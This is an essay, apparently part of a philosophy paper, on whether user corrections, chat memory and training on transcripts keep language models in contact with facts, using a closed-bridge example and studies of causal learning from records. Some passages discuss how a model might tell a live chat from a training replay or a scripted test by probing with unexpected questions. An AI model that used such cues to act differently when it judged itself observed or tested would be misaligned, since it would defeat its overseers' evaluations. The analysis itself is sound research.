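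Raters are swayed by confidence as well as agreement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that people judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise replies that admit uncertainty. If so, they may penalise what was probably the best answer to the driver's original question, that the model did not know whether the bridge was open that day.

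Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because she shares the user's mistake. They therefore conjecture, but do not test, that raters will favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. Chat users who click a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own prompts. But the driver is the only possible rater who has seen the barrier, and a paid rater in an office could only guess which answer was right.

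So ratings can give a model's states the function of being true in areas where raters can check the answers and care about them. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models trained on human ratings are trained for truthfulness, but this doesn't follow for areas where raters can't check the answers or don't care about them.

Their argument also offers little support for correction during a chat. They think that rules about how to update beliefs on new evidence do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for one. They say people get evidence by perceiving things or by hearing from others, but they consider only perception for models. A driver's message looks like hearing from others. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) finds that larger and more capable pretrained models respond to evidence in their context more consistently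 with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. This makes it harder to say that nothing counts as evidence for models, though it doesn't prove that they are bound by the rule.

Shanahan would not call something a belief if its holder could not update it. If he is right, ratings are not enough to give a model beliefs, because the model must also be able to respond to later evidence.

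### Inherited constraint and live correction

Reynolds asks whether anything can find and repair a new error, leaving aside what models represent. He applies the question to an *arrangement*, his term for a model together with the records, tools, sensors and people that can affect its output on a particular task. For example, a driver is part of the arrangement while she is chatting with the model, but a road crew is part of it only if news of what they did reaches the model.

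Some of a system's accuracy comes from corrections that people made in the past. For example, an atlas publisher fixes a border after a complaint, and a model trained on later atlases gets the border right. Reynolds calls this *derivative answerability*, or inherited constraint. It requires that the corrections behind the training text were meant to make the text match the facts. Propagandists also revise what they write, but to suit the party or the audience, and a model trained on their work inherits the effects of those revisions instead. *Live* correction, by contrast, requires a way for a new mismatch with the facts to affect what the system is producing now.

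His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." A laboratory might produce it from a calibrated instrument with logs and routine checks, or a language model might produce it because numbers like that are common in such reports. The sentence means the same thing and may be true in both cases. But if the laboratory's figure is wrong, somebody is likely to find out.

A model may have its errors corrected during training but not afterward. When a developer trains a model on programs that must pass automatic tests, a failed test changes the weights, so errors are corrected as long as the tests are good. The model keeps this improvement after training ends. It may be much better at arithmetic, but if it miscopies today's sales figure, the tests used in training will not catch the error.

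Reynolds sets five conditions for live correction: access to the fact, detection of a mismatch, an independent check, a signal specific enough to act on, and effective uptake. Each can hold to a different degree, but all must hold at least slightly and along one connected path, as they do in the driver's complaint.

Access requires information that varies with the state of the bridge to reach the arrangement. None did until the driver complained, and her complaint depends on whether the barrier is there. Bad news is more likely than good news to arrive this way, because people who cross a bridge without trouble rarely write back.

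The arrangement has to detect that its answer conflicts with the fact. The context contains both the model's "open" and the driver's "closed", so the model can compare them. If the driver had written only that there were orange cones everywhere, the model would still have received the fact but might have missed the conflict.

The check must be independent, so that it doesn't simply repeat the model's error. The model was wrong because its information was old, and the driver's eyesight doesn't depend on that information. If she had asked a second chatbot trained on the same old web pages, it would probably have answered "open" too. Using a different program or person doesn't guarantee independence. Reynolds would measure independence by how often the checker repeats the error when the original answer is wrong, and would also count how often it objects to right answers.

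A user's correction can identify which of a model's claims was wrong. Suppose a model gives directions that cross a bridge, and the user replies, "The bridge is closed." The model can then tell which claim to fix. A vaguer complaint, such as "Your directions were useless", could be about the bridge, an earlier turn on the route, or the estimated journey time, and the model might fix the wrong thing.

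*Uptake* requires the correction to improve the output in time to be useful. The model meets this condition if it withdraws its answer and offers another route, but not if it apologizes and then gives a route over the same bridge. Reynolds compares a thermometer with a monitor that correctly reports when the thermometer has drifted, but whose alerts everybody ignores. Uptake is a concern with language models because a correction conflicts with something the model has just said. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) finds that models are confident and accurate when given true evidence but respond inconsistently to conflicting evidence.

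These conditions describe what an arrangement can do, so counting its corrections is a poor way to tell whether it meets them. There may be few corrections because the assistant is seldom wrong, or many that still leave it giving poor directions.

Reynolds proposes this framework but has not tested it on real systems. In one test he suggests, researchers would give a medical assistant either access to records or a measuring tool, then ask it some questions that published guidelines can answer and others that depend on a current measurement of the patient. Records should help mainly with the guideline questions and the tool mainly with the others. If records alone helped equally with both, that would count against his distinction between routes. Another test would compare two equally accurate checkers with the same information, one from the same family as the model and one trained separately.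 The checker that shares fewer of the model's errors should correct it better.

Reynolds has so far tried the analysis only on simulated data. In one simulation he built in an advantage for his framework to see whether the analysis would find it, and he says such data cannot show that the framework is true of real systems. A simpler explanation is that corrections help because they supply relevant information, and Reynolds accepts that this could predict the same result in the medical test. If "information" means everything the system can use, no test of behaviour alone could tell the two explanations apart. Even if the simpler explanation predicts just as well, the five conditions are still useful for finding where a correction fails.

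### When the user has not seen the bridge

Suppose the user never left home. It rained hard in the night, she remembers that the bridge sometimes floods, and she types that it is closed. Her message is specific and conflicts with the model's answer, and the model may accept it at once. But she would have typed the same thing if the bridge had been open. Her access to the bridge's actual state is therefore very weak, though perhaps not zero, because heavy rain does make a closure more likely. If the bridge happens to be closed, the model is now right by luck, but if it is open, she has talked the model out of a correct answer. This will happen more often the more readily the model accepts corrections. Reynolds would count such harmful changes alongside the repairs.

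The model can reduce this risk in conversation by asking the user how she knows. A user at the barrier can describe it or send a photograph, and an honest user who is guessing will say so. Neither answer is proof, but asking takes little effort, and the writer of an old web page can't be asked.

Conversation can also fail to correct a model when the user repeats something the model wrote. Suppose a man asks the model whether a bridge is open, and it says yes. He tells his wife, who later types into a new chat that she has heard the bridge is open. Her message only repeats the model's own answer, though it looks like a second source. It is not an independent check, so if the answer was wrong, the model has no mismatch to detect. If the model becomes more confident after reading her message, it has counted the same evidence twice. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for how beliefs change over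 many sessions, similarly distinguishes revision caused by outside evidence from drift caused by the model's own bias.

Her husband could have broken the circle by driving across the bridge before he spoke to her. She would then have typed the same sentence, but it would have been a real check.

### After the chat ends

Suppose the driver really is at the barrier and the model accepts her correction. Reynolds points out that, in a chat without memory, the correction lasts only as long as the chat. If the driver opens a new chat the next morning, the model may send her back to the same barrier.

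Saved notes can carry a correction into later conversations without any training. Reynolds mentions the project memory in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and OpenAI's stored conversations, which carry corrections forward only when later sessions load them and they affect the output. But a note saying "bridge closed" will be wrong once the bridge reopens, so the system also needs a way to correct its notes. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes a system that stores beliefs about its surroundings outside the model, tests them against later observations or by experiment, and revises or drops those that the evidence contradicts. The model itself stays frozen. Such a system could correct the note about the bridge, as long as someone or something kept reporting whether the bridge was open.

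If the next model is trained on the transcript and learns that the bridge is closed, the driver's correction outlasts the conversation and reaches every user of that model. But on Reynolds's account, the correction has then become inherited constraint, so when the county reopens the bridge, the new model will keep answering "closed" until somebody corrects it again.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the fact changes and how often the developer trains. Reynolds allows uptake to be slow, as long as it comes early enough to help. If a developer retrained a model every night on that day's reports from drivers, the drivers, developer and model would together have a slow live route. The model would learn in time about a bridge closed for repairs until spring, but not about one closed by a flood for an afternoon. With months between models, training is better suited to facts that rarely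 change, such as the spelling of a village's name.

Transcripts can also teach a model habits that outlast any particular road closure. After many exchanges in which drivers report barriers, a later model may learn to look up the county's road notices or ask whether anyone has been to the bridge that day, rather than answer from its weights alone. The habit comes from past conversations, but it leads the model to use whatever sources of current information it has.

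All this assumes that the corrections in the transcripts came from people who knew the facts. If the driver at the barrier and the user guessing from her kitchen typed the same sentence and received the same reply, a developer who has only the text cannot tell which transcript to train on.

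## The objection that any exchange can become training data

A developer comparing two identical transcripts knows that they are transcripts, but a model reading the driver's complaint may be unable to distinguish a live conversation from a saved one. The driver could be standing at the barrier, or the complaint could come from a file the developer saved months ago. A sceptic will say that this undermines the case for conversation, because any exchange can later become training data and so can't settle whether the model is in touch with anything besides training data.

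The objection starts from a claim about what developers do with chats, and that claim is mostly true.

### Which chats developers may train on

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on conversations with ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex, unless the user opts out. OpenAI's *Data Controls FAQ* adds that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats. It trains on data from business customers and from the API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, only if those customers opt in.

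If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. A driver who has just reached a barrier is quite likely to click thumbs down. Corrections may therefore enter training more often than ordinary chats do.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and leaves out incognito chats. It may also use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its safety team. But Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic used to train on chats only if users had switched the setting on, and now does so unless they switch it off. Existing users had until 28 September 2025 to accept or decline, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*.

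Google trains on chats with its assistant Gemini while a setting named "Keep activity" is on, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Engadget reports that the setting is on by default. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the policies of six large American developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on chats by default. The finding about Anthropic seems to conflict with reports by Wheeler and Engadget that the company adopted this default in August or September of that year.

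Chats can also reach a training set indirectly. King and colleagues note that OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared, and dropped the feature after a public backlash. Anyone can paste a conversation into a forum, where another developer's crawler may collect it.

"Any exchange" is a little too strong, since developers promise to leave some chats out of training. But the objection only requires that training include enough chats that a model can't use a chat's topic or the user's writing style to rule out a replay.

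### Three worries in one

The objection runs together three worries that call for different answers.

One version of the objection is about *recognition*. The same text could reach a model in a live exchange or in training, so nothing in the text proves that the exchange is live. Another is about *absorption*. Once a developer trains the model on a correction, the correction is one more text in the training data, and the model seems to be back to learning from what people wrote. The last is about *imitation*. A model trained on exchanges can learn to produce the human's side as well as its own, so the "user" who complains about the bridge may not be a real person.

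None of these follows just from the fact that a chat can later enter training. If someone records a phone call and plays it back next year, it was still a phone call. Using the transcript later can't change the fact that the driver was at the barrier, the model's answer reached her, and what she typed next depended on that answer.

The worry about recognition therefore also depends on the model being unable to tell which occasion it is in. Even then, the conclusion is only about what the model knows of its own situation, not what it can learn about the bridge.

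### Is this conversation live?

A model has only the text to go on, so to tell live chats from training texts it needs a cue that is more common in live chats. One example is the hurried way people type to a chatbot, with no capitals and incomplete questions. Suppose a text is equally likely to be either kind before the cue is taken into account. If the cue appears in 900 of 1,000 live chats and 10 of 1,000 training texts, then 98.9 percent of the 910 texts with the cue are live.

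Then the developer adds transcripts of earlier chats to the training texts, which raises the share of training texts with the cue from 1 percent to 60 percent. Live chats look the same as before, but 600 training texts now have the cue too. Only 900 of the 1,500 texts with the cue are live, so the model's confidence that such a text is live should fall to 60 percent.

These rates are made up. If transcripts have the cue as often as live chats do, about two thirds of all training texts would have to be transcripts to reach the higher rate. That share is implausible for pretraining, which uses enormous collections of web pages, but possible for a later stage that consists mostly of conversations. If only one training text in twenty were a transcript, the figure would be 94.3 percent.

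A determined sceptic will reply that the web pages are irrelevant. The model's input already looks like a chat, so the right comparison is between live chats and training texts that look exactly like them. No cue can separate two identical-looking texts, so the odds that a given chat is live depend only on how many there are of each.

Even though any chat can become training data, treating every chat as live can still be right most of the time. Every real transcript began as a live chat, and developers need not train on all of them. Suppose a developer trains a new model on a tenth of the old model's chats, once each, and the new model later has as many chats as the old one did. There will then be ten live chats for every chat in the training data, so treating every chat as live will be right 91 percent of the time. If the developer also adds nineteen invented conversations for each real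 transcript, there will be twenty training conversations for every ten live chats, and the figure drops to 33 percent.

I would not put much weight on any one of these numbers.

 

Nobody outside the companies knows the real counts, and the model can't work them out during an exchange. The method also assumes that every occasion is equally likely to be the present one, which philosophers who work on self-locating belief dispute. But the calculation shows that the possibility of a replay doesn't by itself make a replay as likely as a live exchange.

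A model's weights reach their final values only when training stops, but the model can't inspect them to see whether they are final, so it can't rule out that it is still in training. Even if it knew that training had ended, it couldn't assume that an exchange was live, because developers also test finished models on stored or invented conversations. Any kind of replay creates the same difficulty for the model.

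Stored copies may also differ from the originals. Anthropic excludes from its training data raw content from connectors, which let Claude read a user's files in services such as Google Drive, unless someone has copied that content into the chat. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. A context that contains the raw contents of a user's files, or her full address, is therefore somewhat more likely to be live than a stored copy. Researchers have measured how well models use such signs, but an imperfect score would not satisfy a sceptic who demands proof. If a stored copy matches the original token for token, a model that concludes "live" from the original will conclude the same from the copy.

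### Is the bridge closed?

The model's belief about the bridge behaves differently. Suppose that, before anyone reports, the bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. Drivers write "closed" 80 percent of the time when it is closed and 10 percent of the time when it is open, because some stop at the wrong bridge or are joking. Over 1,000 mornings with the bridge closed and 1,000 with it open, that gives 800 true reports of "closed" and 100 false ones, so such a report is right 88.9 percent of the time.

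That sum doesn't depend on whether the conversation is live. A driver's report is equally good evidence about the bridge that morning whether the model reads it from a file or right after she sends it.

A recording can undermine the inference from the bridge's state that morning to its state now. If a closed bridge has since reopened with probability one half, and an open one has stayed open, the chance that the bridge is closed now is half of 88.9 percent, or 44.4 percent, so the model would do better to say that it is open.

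Doubt about whether a chat is live can therefore affect a model's beliefs about the world, because it makes the model less sure of the date. A model that is 60 percent sure the chat is live, and otherwise takes it for a recording of that age, should put the chance that the bridge is closed now at 71.1 percent, which is 60 percent of 88.9 plus 40 percent of 44.4. If it is 98.9 percent sure, it should put the chance at 88.4 percent, close to the 88.9 percent it would give if it were certain the chat was live. The same doubt would not change its belief about how a village's name is spelled.

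Dating the message prevents much of the damage. "The bridge was closed on the morning of 3 May" stays true, and a model can learn it just as well from a transcript as from the driver. The model still has to work out the current date before it gives directions.

### What is left of a correction after training

A correction loses something when a developer trains on it, and to that extent the absorption worry is justified. In the chat, the driver's "closed" came right after the model's "open" and clearly overruled it. In the training data, it competes with every page that describes the road as open. The new model also can't check who said what, because models can't access the original training data after training, as Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains.

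The driver also can't easily take the exchange back. If she finds out the next day that she was at the wrong bridge, she can switch off the training setting, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says her data will stay in models already trained and in training already under way.

The obvious reply is that a record stays linked to the event it records. A photograph of the barrier is still a photograph of that barrier after the county removes it, and the same is true of the driver's words in the file.

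*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on training new models on the output of old ones, argues that such text contains more than the old model had already learned, because people add to it. They pick the best of many replies, and choosing one out of 1,024 can add up to ten bits of information, as much as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. They also point out mistakes, which the essay describes as especially valuable, and bring in facts that were never public. In one example, someone uses an old model to write a blog post from a private database. If that person then dies, the post may be the only trace of the database that any later model will see.

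The driver's complaint is a bit like that blog post. Her message is "one more text," but it may be the only one that records that the bridge was closed that morning.

Still, the reply from causal history shows only that a link exists, not whether the new model can use it. The link is also only to a past observation, so the new model can't get the driver to look again. Some parts of the transcript may also lack this link. Google's reviewers suggest better responses to some of the chats they read, and Google uses these suggestions to improve its models. The driver's message would still come from the bridge, but the next model could learn its answer from a reviewer who has never been near it.

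The reply also assumes that there was an event in the first place.

### Users who were never there

Developers already train models on conversations that never took place. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025) describes 8,443 synthetic conversations for training voice assistants, on topics such as event planning, customer service and medicine. Software rejected any conversation that failed a series of checks, including one that no name appeared in a reply before it had appeared in the user's words or in the facts supplied for the reply. The checks tested whether a conversation was internally consistent, so one about a closed bridge could pass them all even if the bridge did not exist. The collection yielded 290,571 training examples, about 34 for each invented conversation.

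When a language model invents a user who says "my cat Biscuit", the word "cat" still has its ordinary history and presumably still means cats, but "Biscuit" doesn't refer to any particular animal. The reply from causal history fails here because no real event involving Biscuit shaped the text. The text has only a general link to the real conversations from which the model learned how people talk about their cats.

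A model can also copy the timing of messages, so a long pause before "ok I'm at the bridge now" doesn't guarantee that anybody drove there. *Modeling Real-Time Interactive Conversations as Timed Diarized Transcripts* (2024) describes simulating live conversation from two people's messenger history, with their consent. The transcripts in the title record who wrote each message and when.

Imitation, unlike recording, makes the reports in the bridge example less reliable. Suppose a perfect imitator of drivers cannot see the bridge. It writes "closed" as often as drivers do overall, which is 45 percent of the time, the average of 80 percent when the bridge is closed and 10 percent when it is open. Because it does so at the same rate whether the bridge is closed or open, its reports leave the model's odds even. If half of the messages the model receives come from drivers and half from the imitator,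 a report of "closed" is right 69.4 percent of the time, down from 88.9 percent when all of them come from drivers.

This makes imitation the most damaging of the three worries for the claim that conversation keeps beliefs in contact with the facts. An imitation of a driver has the same wording but no evidence behind it, whereas a recording of a real driver still contains her evidence, even if it is old.

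A model can sometimes detect that its user is an imitation by asking an unexpected question. *InteractionBench* (2026), a test for voice assistants, includes ten conversations about everyday tasks, such as a grocery list or a road trip, that the model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in advance. The testers voice only the user's lines, and the assistant under test gives its own replies. At one point the user asks which store to go to without having named one, and a good assistant should reply that the user hasn't said. The exchange happens in real time and sounds like a conversation, but if the assistant asked this user an unexpected question, the next scripted line would not answer it.

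That trick won't work if a second model plays the user and makes up its lines as it goes, because it will fit its answers to whatever the first model asks. The first model could be right that the exchange is live and still learn nothing new about the bridge, because the second model can't see it.

### Surprise

Perhaps a model can tell that a message came from outside by how unexpected it was. The driver writes that the bridge is closed because forty geese are sitting on it. If the model were making up her side of the conversation, it might mention geese once in 10,000 times, whereas real people might mention them once in 500. If the two sources were equally likely to begin with, the mention of geese makes it 95.2 percent likely that a real person wrote the message.

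This argument is a good answer to the worry that the model is only talking to itself. It doesn't help the model tell a live exchange from a training transcript, because the geese are just as surprising in a transcript, and pretraining is full of surprises from outside. If the model has already trained on the same transcript, the geese may seem less odd the second time, so familiarity could hint at a replay. A transcript the model hasn't seen before would give no such hint.

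Surprise is an even poorer guide to truth. People often say unexpected things when they are joking or lying, and many claims seem improbable because claims like them are usually false. The message about geese may show that somebody outside the model wrote it, but it doesn't show that there are any geese. Confirming that might require other evidence, such as a photograph.

### Knowing without being certain

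The sceptic asks for proof that a chat is live, but people know many things without being able to rule out every alternative. A driver who sees a barrier across a bridge can know that the bridge is closed, even though a film crew might have put up a fake barrier. By the same standard, a model might know that a chat is live even if it can't rule out that it is a replay of an earlier one.

That is fair against anyone who demands certainty, but how much it helps depends on how common replays are. If film crews had put fake barriers across half the bridges in the county, many people would say that the driver doesn't know her bridge is closed, even if she happened to stop at a real barrier. Similarly, a model that takes a chat to be live has some claim to know it if such judgments are right 98.9 percent of the time, but is guessing if they are right only 60 percent of the time.

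Even a very high figure may not be enough. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million has excellent reason to think she will lose, yet most people wouldn't say she knows it before the draw. One explanation is that she would believe the same thing if her ticket were going to win. Similarly, the model would take a chat to be live even if it were an exact copy. However often that belief is true, it fails the rough test of contact, because it wouldn't change if the chat weren't live.

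The belief that the bridge was closed does better on that test, because the driver probably wouldn't have complained if there had been no barrier. So a model could know that the bridge was closed that morning without knowing whether it was talking to anyone, which is odd but not contradictory. A historian who learns about a flood from an old letter is in a similar position, though she knows she is reading a letter.

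Some philosophers reject the test as a requirement for knowledge, partly because hardly anyone's belief that they are awake, or that they are not a brain in a vat as in Putnam's thought experiment, would pass it. If the sceptic relies on the test, the objection to language models applies to people too.

### Memory, dreams and the person who runs the screen

People also replay conversations when they remember, dream or rehearse them, and no single feature of an experience proves that it is happening now. If this doesn't cut people off from the world, it is unclear why the possibility of replay should cut off a model.

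Psychologists use the term *reality monitoring* for the ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or imagination. In tests with pairs of words, people often mistake a word they made up for one they saw. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on six models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model had to invent the second. When asked immediately who had supplied the second word, the models identified all of their own words. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they were right about 66.4 percent of the user's words and 47.6 percent of their own, so they credited about half of their own words to the user.

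Telling the models after each answer whether they had been right did not improve their overall accuracy. Without this feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76.3 percent of the user's words and 38.5 percent of their own. With it, the figures were 56.5 and 56.7 percent. They attributed more of the words to themselves, but their average accuracy stayed at about 57 percent. Results differed widely between models, and one started giving systematically reversed answers. Newer models may well do better, but a model that mistakes its own words for the user's can treat its own error as outside confirmation.

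Ranjan and colleagues tested the ability to identify who said a word, not whether a conversation was live, so their results give only general support to the comparison with people. The results suggest that neither people nor models keep a reliable record of where each item came from.

The comparison with people fails because models encounter replays far more often. Replaying old conversations is a routine part of training models, and developers disclose it on their help pages. Most people know the idea that today's conversation is an exact copy of an old one only as a philosophical hypothetical. People do dream often, but dreams rarely repeat a whole conversation word for word, and people wake up from them.

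A closer human case is Izzy, who is in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen. Whoever runs the screen could show him last year's messages. Izzy could check for this by asking his correspondent to begin her next message with the word "rhubarb". If it didn't, he would have reason to be suspicious, because he remembers what he asked.

A model working through a transcript can't do this, because the file supplies both sides of the conversation, including the words attributed to the model. If an earlier model asked for "rhubarb", then "rhubarb" comes next in the file, and the reply matches the request. If no one asked for anything, there is no request for the reply to get wrong. Izzy has a memory that the person running the screen can't edit, but the model's only record of what it has said in the conversation is the context, which other people assemble.

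The developer's control over what a model reads is the best answer to the comparison with humans. A developer can change the date, invent search results, and write both the user's messages and text that appears to be the model's own. If the model checks something by reading more text, the developer can control that text too. A person who doubts her memory of the bridge can usually walk there without anyone approving the trip or deciding what she will see.

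Developers can control a model's exchanges without deceiving it, though, and most of the time they have no reason to fake a road closure. A prisoner whose letters all pass through an honest guard can still learn from them that her sister has moved house. But she depends on the guard in a way her sister doesn't, and she can't check his honesty by reading another letter he has handed her. Developers could improve a model's position somewhat by reserving certain signals for honest messages, but the model would then be relying on them to keep their word.

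## Formal results on learning by acting and learning from records

People often learn things by trying them, but a model in pretraining can only read about what other people tried. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out a good deal about what a learner misses when it can't act. Some of what people learn by acting can also be learned from records of other people's actions, depending on what the records contain.

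### Seeing and doing

A driver who sees a barrier across a bridge can infer that the bridge is probably damaged, but putting a barrier across a bridge doesn't damage it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(damaged | barrier) is the probability that the bridge is damaged, given that there is a barrier across it. P(damaged | do(barrier)) is the probability that it is damaged, given that somebody put a barrier there whatever the bridge's condition. The first probability is much higher than the probability of damage when nothing is known about barriers, and the second is equal to it.

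Observation alone often can't identify a cause because several causal explanations fit the same records. Suppose a county texts residents a traffic warning on 200 of 1,000 mornings. The roads are quiet on 160 of those 200 mornings and on 80 of the other 800. Perhaps the warnings keep people at home, or the county sends them on exactly the mornings when it rains hard and the rain keeps people at home.

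Both stories predict exactly these figures, so more records would not separate them. The county could separate them with an experiment, by sending warnings on mornings chosen at random. If the warnings work, the roads would be quiet on 80 percent of the mornings with a warning. If only the rain matters, they would be quiet on 24 percent, the same as mornings in general.

Rain is a *confounder* here, a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. An analyst can sometimes correct for a confounder without an experiment. If the records include the weather, and the county sometimes forgets a warning on a wet day and sometimes sends one on a dry day, she can compare traffic with and without a warning on wet mornings, do the same for dry mornings, and average the two results, weighted by how common each kind of weather is. But she has to assume that nothing else affects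 both the warnings and the traffic, and she can't confirm that from the records.

### The two doors

A model that learned from records can make a related mistake as soon as it acts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. The records show which box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew.

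A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each door half the time and always finds the prize. As long as it is only predicting the expert, this works perfectly. Once she opens A, Bayes' theorem gives

P(prize at A | opened A) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that she would open A if the prize were at A or at B.

Now the model has to open a door itself, without knowing where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking at random, and happens to pick A. If it treats this choice as it treated hers, it becomes certain that the prize is at A, and it would have become just as certain about B. But the 1 and the 0 describe someone who knew the answer. The model was equally likely to open A wherever the prize was, so both numbers should be ½, and then

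P(prize at A | do(open A)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The model can still learn from what is behind the door. Finding the prize raises the probability that the prize was at A from one half to one, and finding the frog lowers it to zero. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". A model that was already certain of the prize can't update its probabilities when it finds the frog. Its calculation comes out as zero divided by zero, because nobody in the records ever opened a door and found a frog.

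With an expert who sometimes makes mistakes, the calculation no longer breaks down, but it can go wrong in a way that is harder to notice. Ortega and colleagues also consider five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third of what they were. But if the model mistakes its own choice for the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, because the expert plays the best machine six times as often as any other. The loss therefore doubles the odds. After two losses in a row, the model would raise its estimate of the chance that machine 3 is the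 best from 20 percent to 50 percent, when the correct estimate is about 3 percent.

Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs in which the model treated its choices as evidence and three in which it treated them as interventions. When it treated them as evidence, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times out of 20 in one run, mostly played a different wrong machine in another, and found the best machine in the last. When it treated them as interventions, it moved towards the best machine in all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the results.

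A language model is in this position whenever it reads its own earlier reply. People who write "the bridge is open" usually have some reason to think so. If a model writes the same words based on old information, then reads them as if someone else had written them, it becomes more confident because of its own guess. The turn markers allow it to discount its own words, but whether it does so depends on training, and the models that Ranjan and colleagues tested often attributed their own words to the user.

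To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and having an expert who knows the answer show what she would have done. The training program then rewards the model for giving her action a high probability. This works in principle if the model is flexible enough, but the expert has to be there. They regarded the problem as open when there is only a file of her past actions, without her reasons. If the model opens B where she opened A, the file doesn't show what happens next. The training program can't use the outcome of another game in which she opened B, because the prize was somewhere else in that game.

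The problem arises when people in the records knew more than the records show, which isn't true of all records. If half the people who opened doors had been guessing, seeing someone open A would make A only 75 percent likely. If all of them had been guessing, A would be 50 percent likely, which is also the right probability when the model itself chooses A. Old chats contain many confident assistant answers that turned out to be wrong, sometimes followed by the user's correction. A model trained on them could learn that an assistant's confident answer is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

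### Learning to experiment from a file

Pearl has argued that a system trained only to fit observed data can't reason about actions or experiments, however sophisticated its method. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, similarly hold that understanding causes requires acting and getting feedback, and that a program that doesn't do this could not generalise beyond its training. If this is right, no number of transcripts could substitute for an exchange.

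In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on records of experiments run by an expert program. Each record covered a system of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others, and the pattern of effects changed from record to record. The expert first had five turns to experiment. On each turn, it set one variable to a high or low value and observed the effect on the others. Then it received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and made the best move. The network learned to predict the expert's moves and never made any of its own during training.

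In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then let the network act in new systems where E depended mainly on D, with the goal of raising E. The network ran the experiments, used what it learned about D, and earned close to the maximum reward, whereas a network that had only memorised which variables matter would have left D alone. It chose the best moves more often than simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever experiment had given the highest E or going by correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered each time. The network learned to experiment only on those, even when it had never seen those five together.

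The network still needed to run its own experiments. It did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental turns or replaced them with turns in which it only observed the variables changing. It also needed varied records. The original training set covered 1,277 patterns of cause and effect. With 428 patterns, the network did less well on new systems, and with 195 it did quite badly.

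Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had received only pretraining. To win a text game, the model had to choose the object that was unique in colour, shape or texture. It had to find out which property counted by altering objects and seeing what the game rewarded. Its context included four worked games, but the property that counted in the test had never counted in those games. Chinchilla could still find it, but only if the worked games came with explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also picked the best of ten sets of worked games, judging them on the properties that did appear in the examples, so the model might well have failed with less help.

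This network learned well from a file, despite the problem Ortega and colleagues found with learning that way, because the file contained everything that justified the expert's last move. The expert with the five variables started out ignorant, and the file recorded what it found out, whereas the expert with the doors knew where the prize was before the record began.

Lampinen and colleagues give a formal argument for why this can work. They assume a finite set of variables without causal loops, effects that add up before a final adjustment to each variable, and an expert whose experiments are certain to reveal the pattern. The learner must be able to set any variable and to repeat the expert's experiments on a new system. It then has all the information it needs, though the argument doesn't guarantee that it will use that information well. They note that some of these assumptions are easy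 to relax, but real systems often have loops, and some variables, such as the weather, are impossible to set.

I think the claim that records can never replace interaction is too strong. A model can learn from records how to investigate, including how to investigate things that nobody in the records looked into, but it can't learn from them what a new system is like. For example, a model could learn from transcripts to ask a driver whether she can see a barrier, but it would still have to ask her to find out. Ma and Narayanan are right that interaction is necessary at that point, though a model can learn how to interact before it has interacted with anything. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train on their own actions to do better than models trained only on records.

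Lampinen and colleagues point out that when a scientist reports what happened after she changed one thing, her readers learn the result of an intervention, not just a correlation. Some transcripts record small experiments of this kind. For example, the model suggests holding down a printer's power button for ten seconds, and the user tries it and writes back that the printer now works.

### What a transcript keeps and loses

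A transcript nearly always records what people and the model did, or at least what they typed. It includes the driver's question, the model's answer, the driver's complaint, and perhaps the search results that the software added to the context.

Chat records often omit people's reasons for what they do. Suppose many drivers ask for directions by the hill road. Some have heard that the bridge is closed and others like the view, but most don't mention their reasons. A model trained on these chats could later take its own suggestion of the hill road as a sign that the bridge is closed, which is the same mistake as in the example with the doors. A driver who writes "I'm going by the hill road because there's a barrier on the bridge" prevents this mistake by stating the reason.

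Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on records in which the winning object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards did not show which property mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those given explanations about texture chose by texture. Presumably, wrong explanations would have influenced their choices just as much.

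The *date* survives only if somebody puts it in the text.

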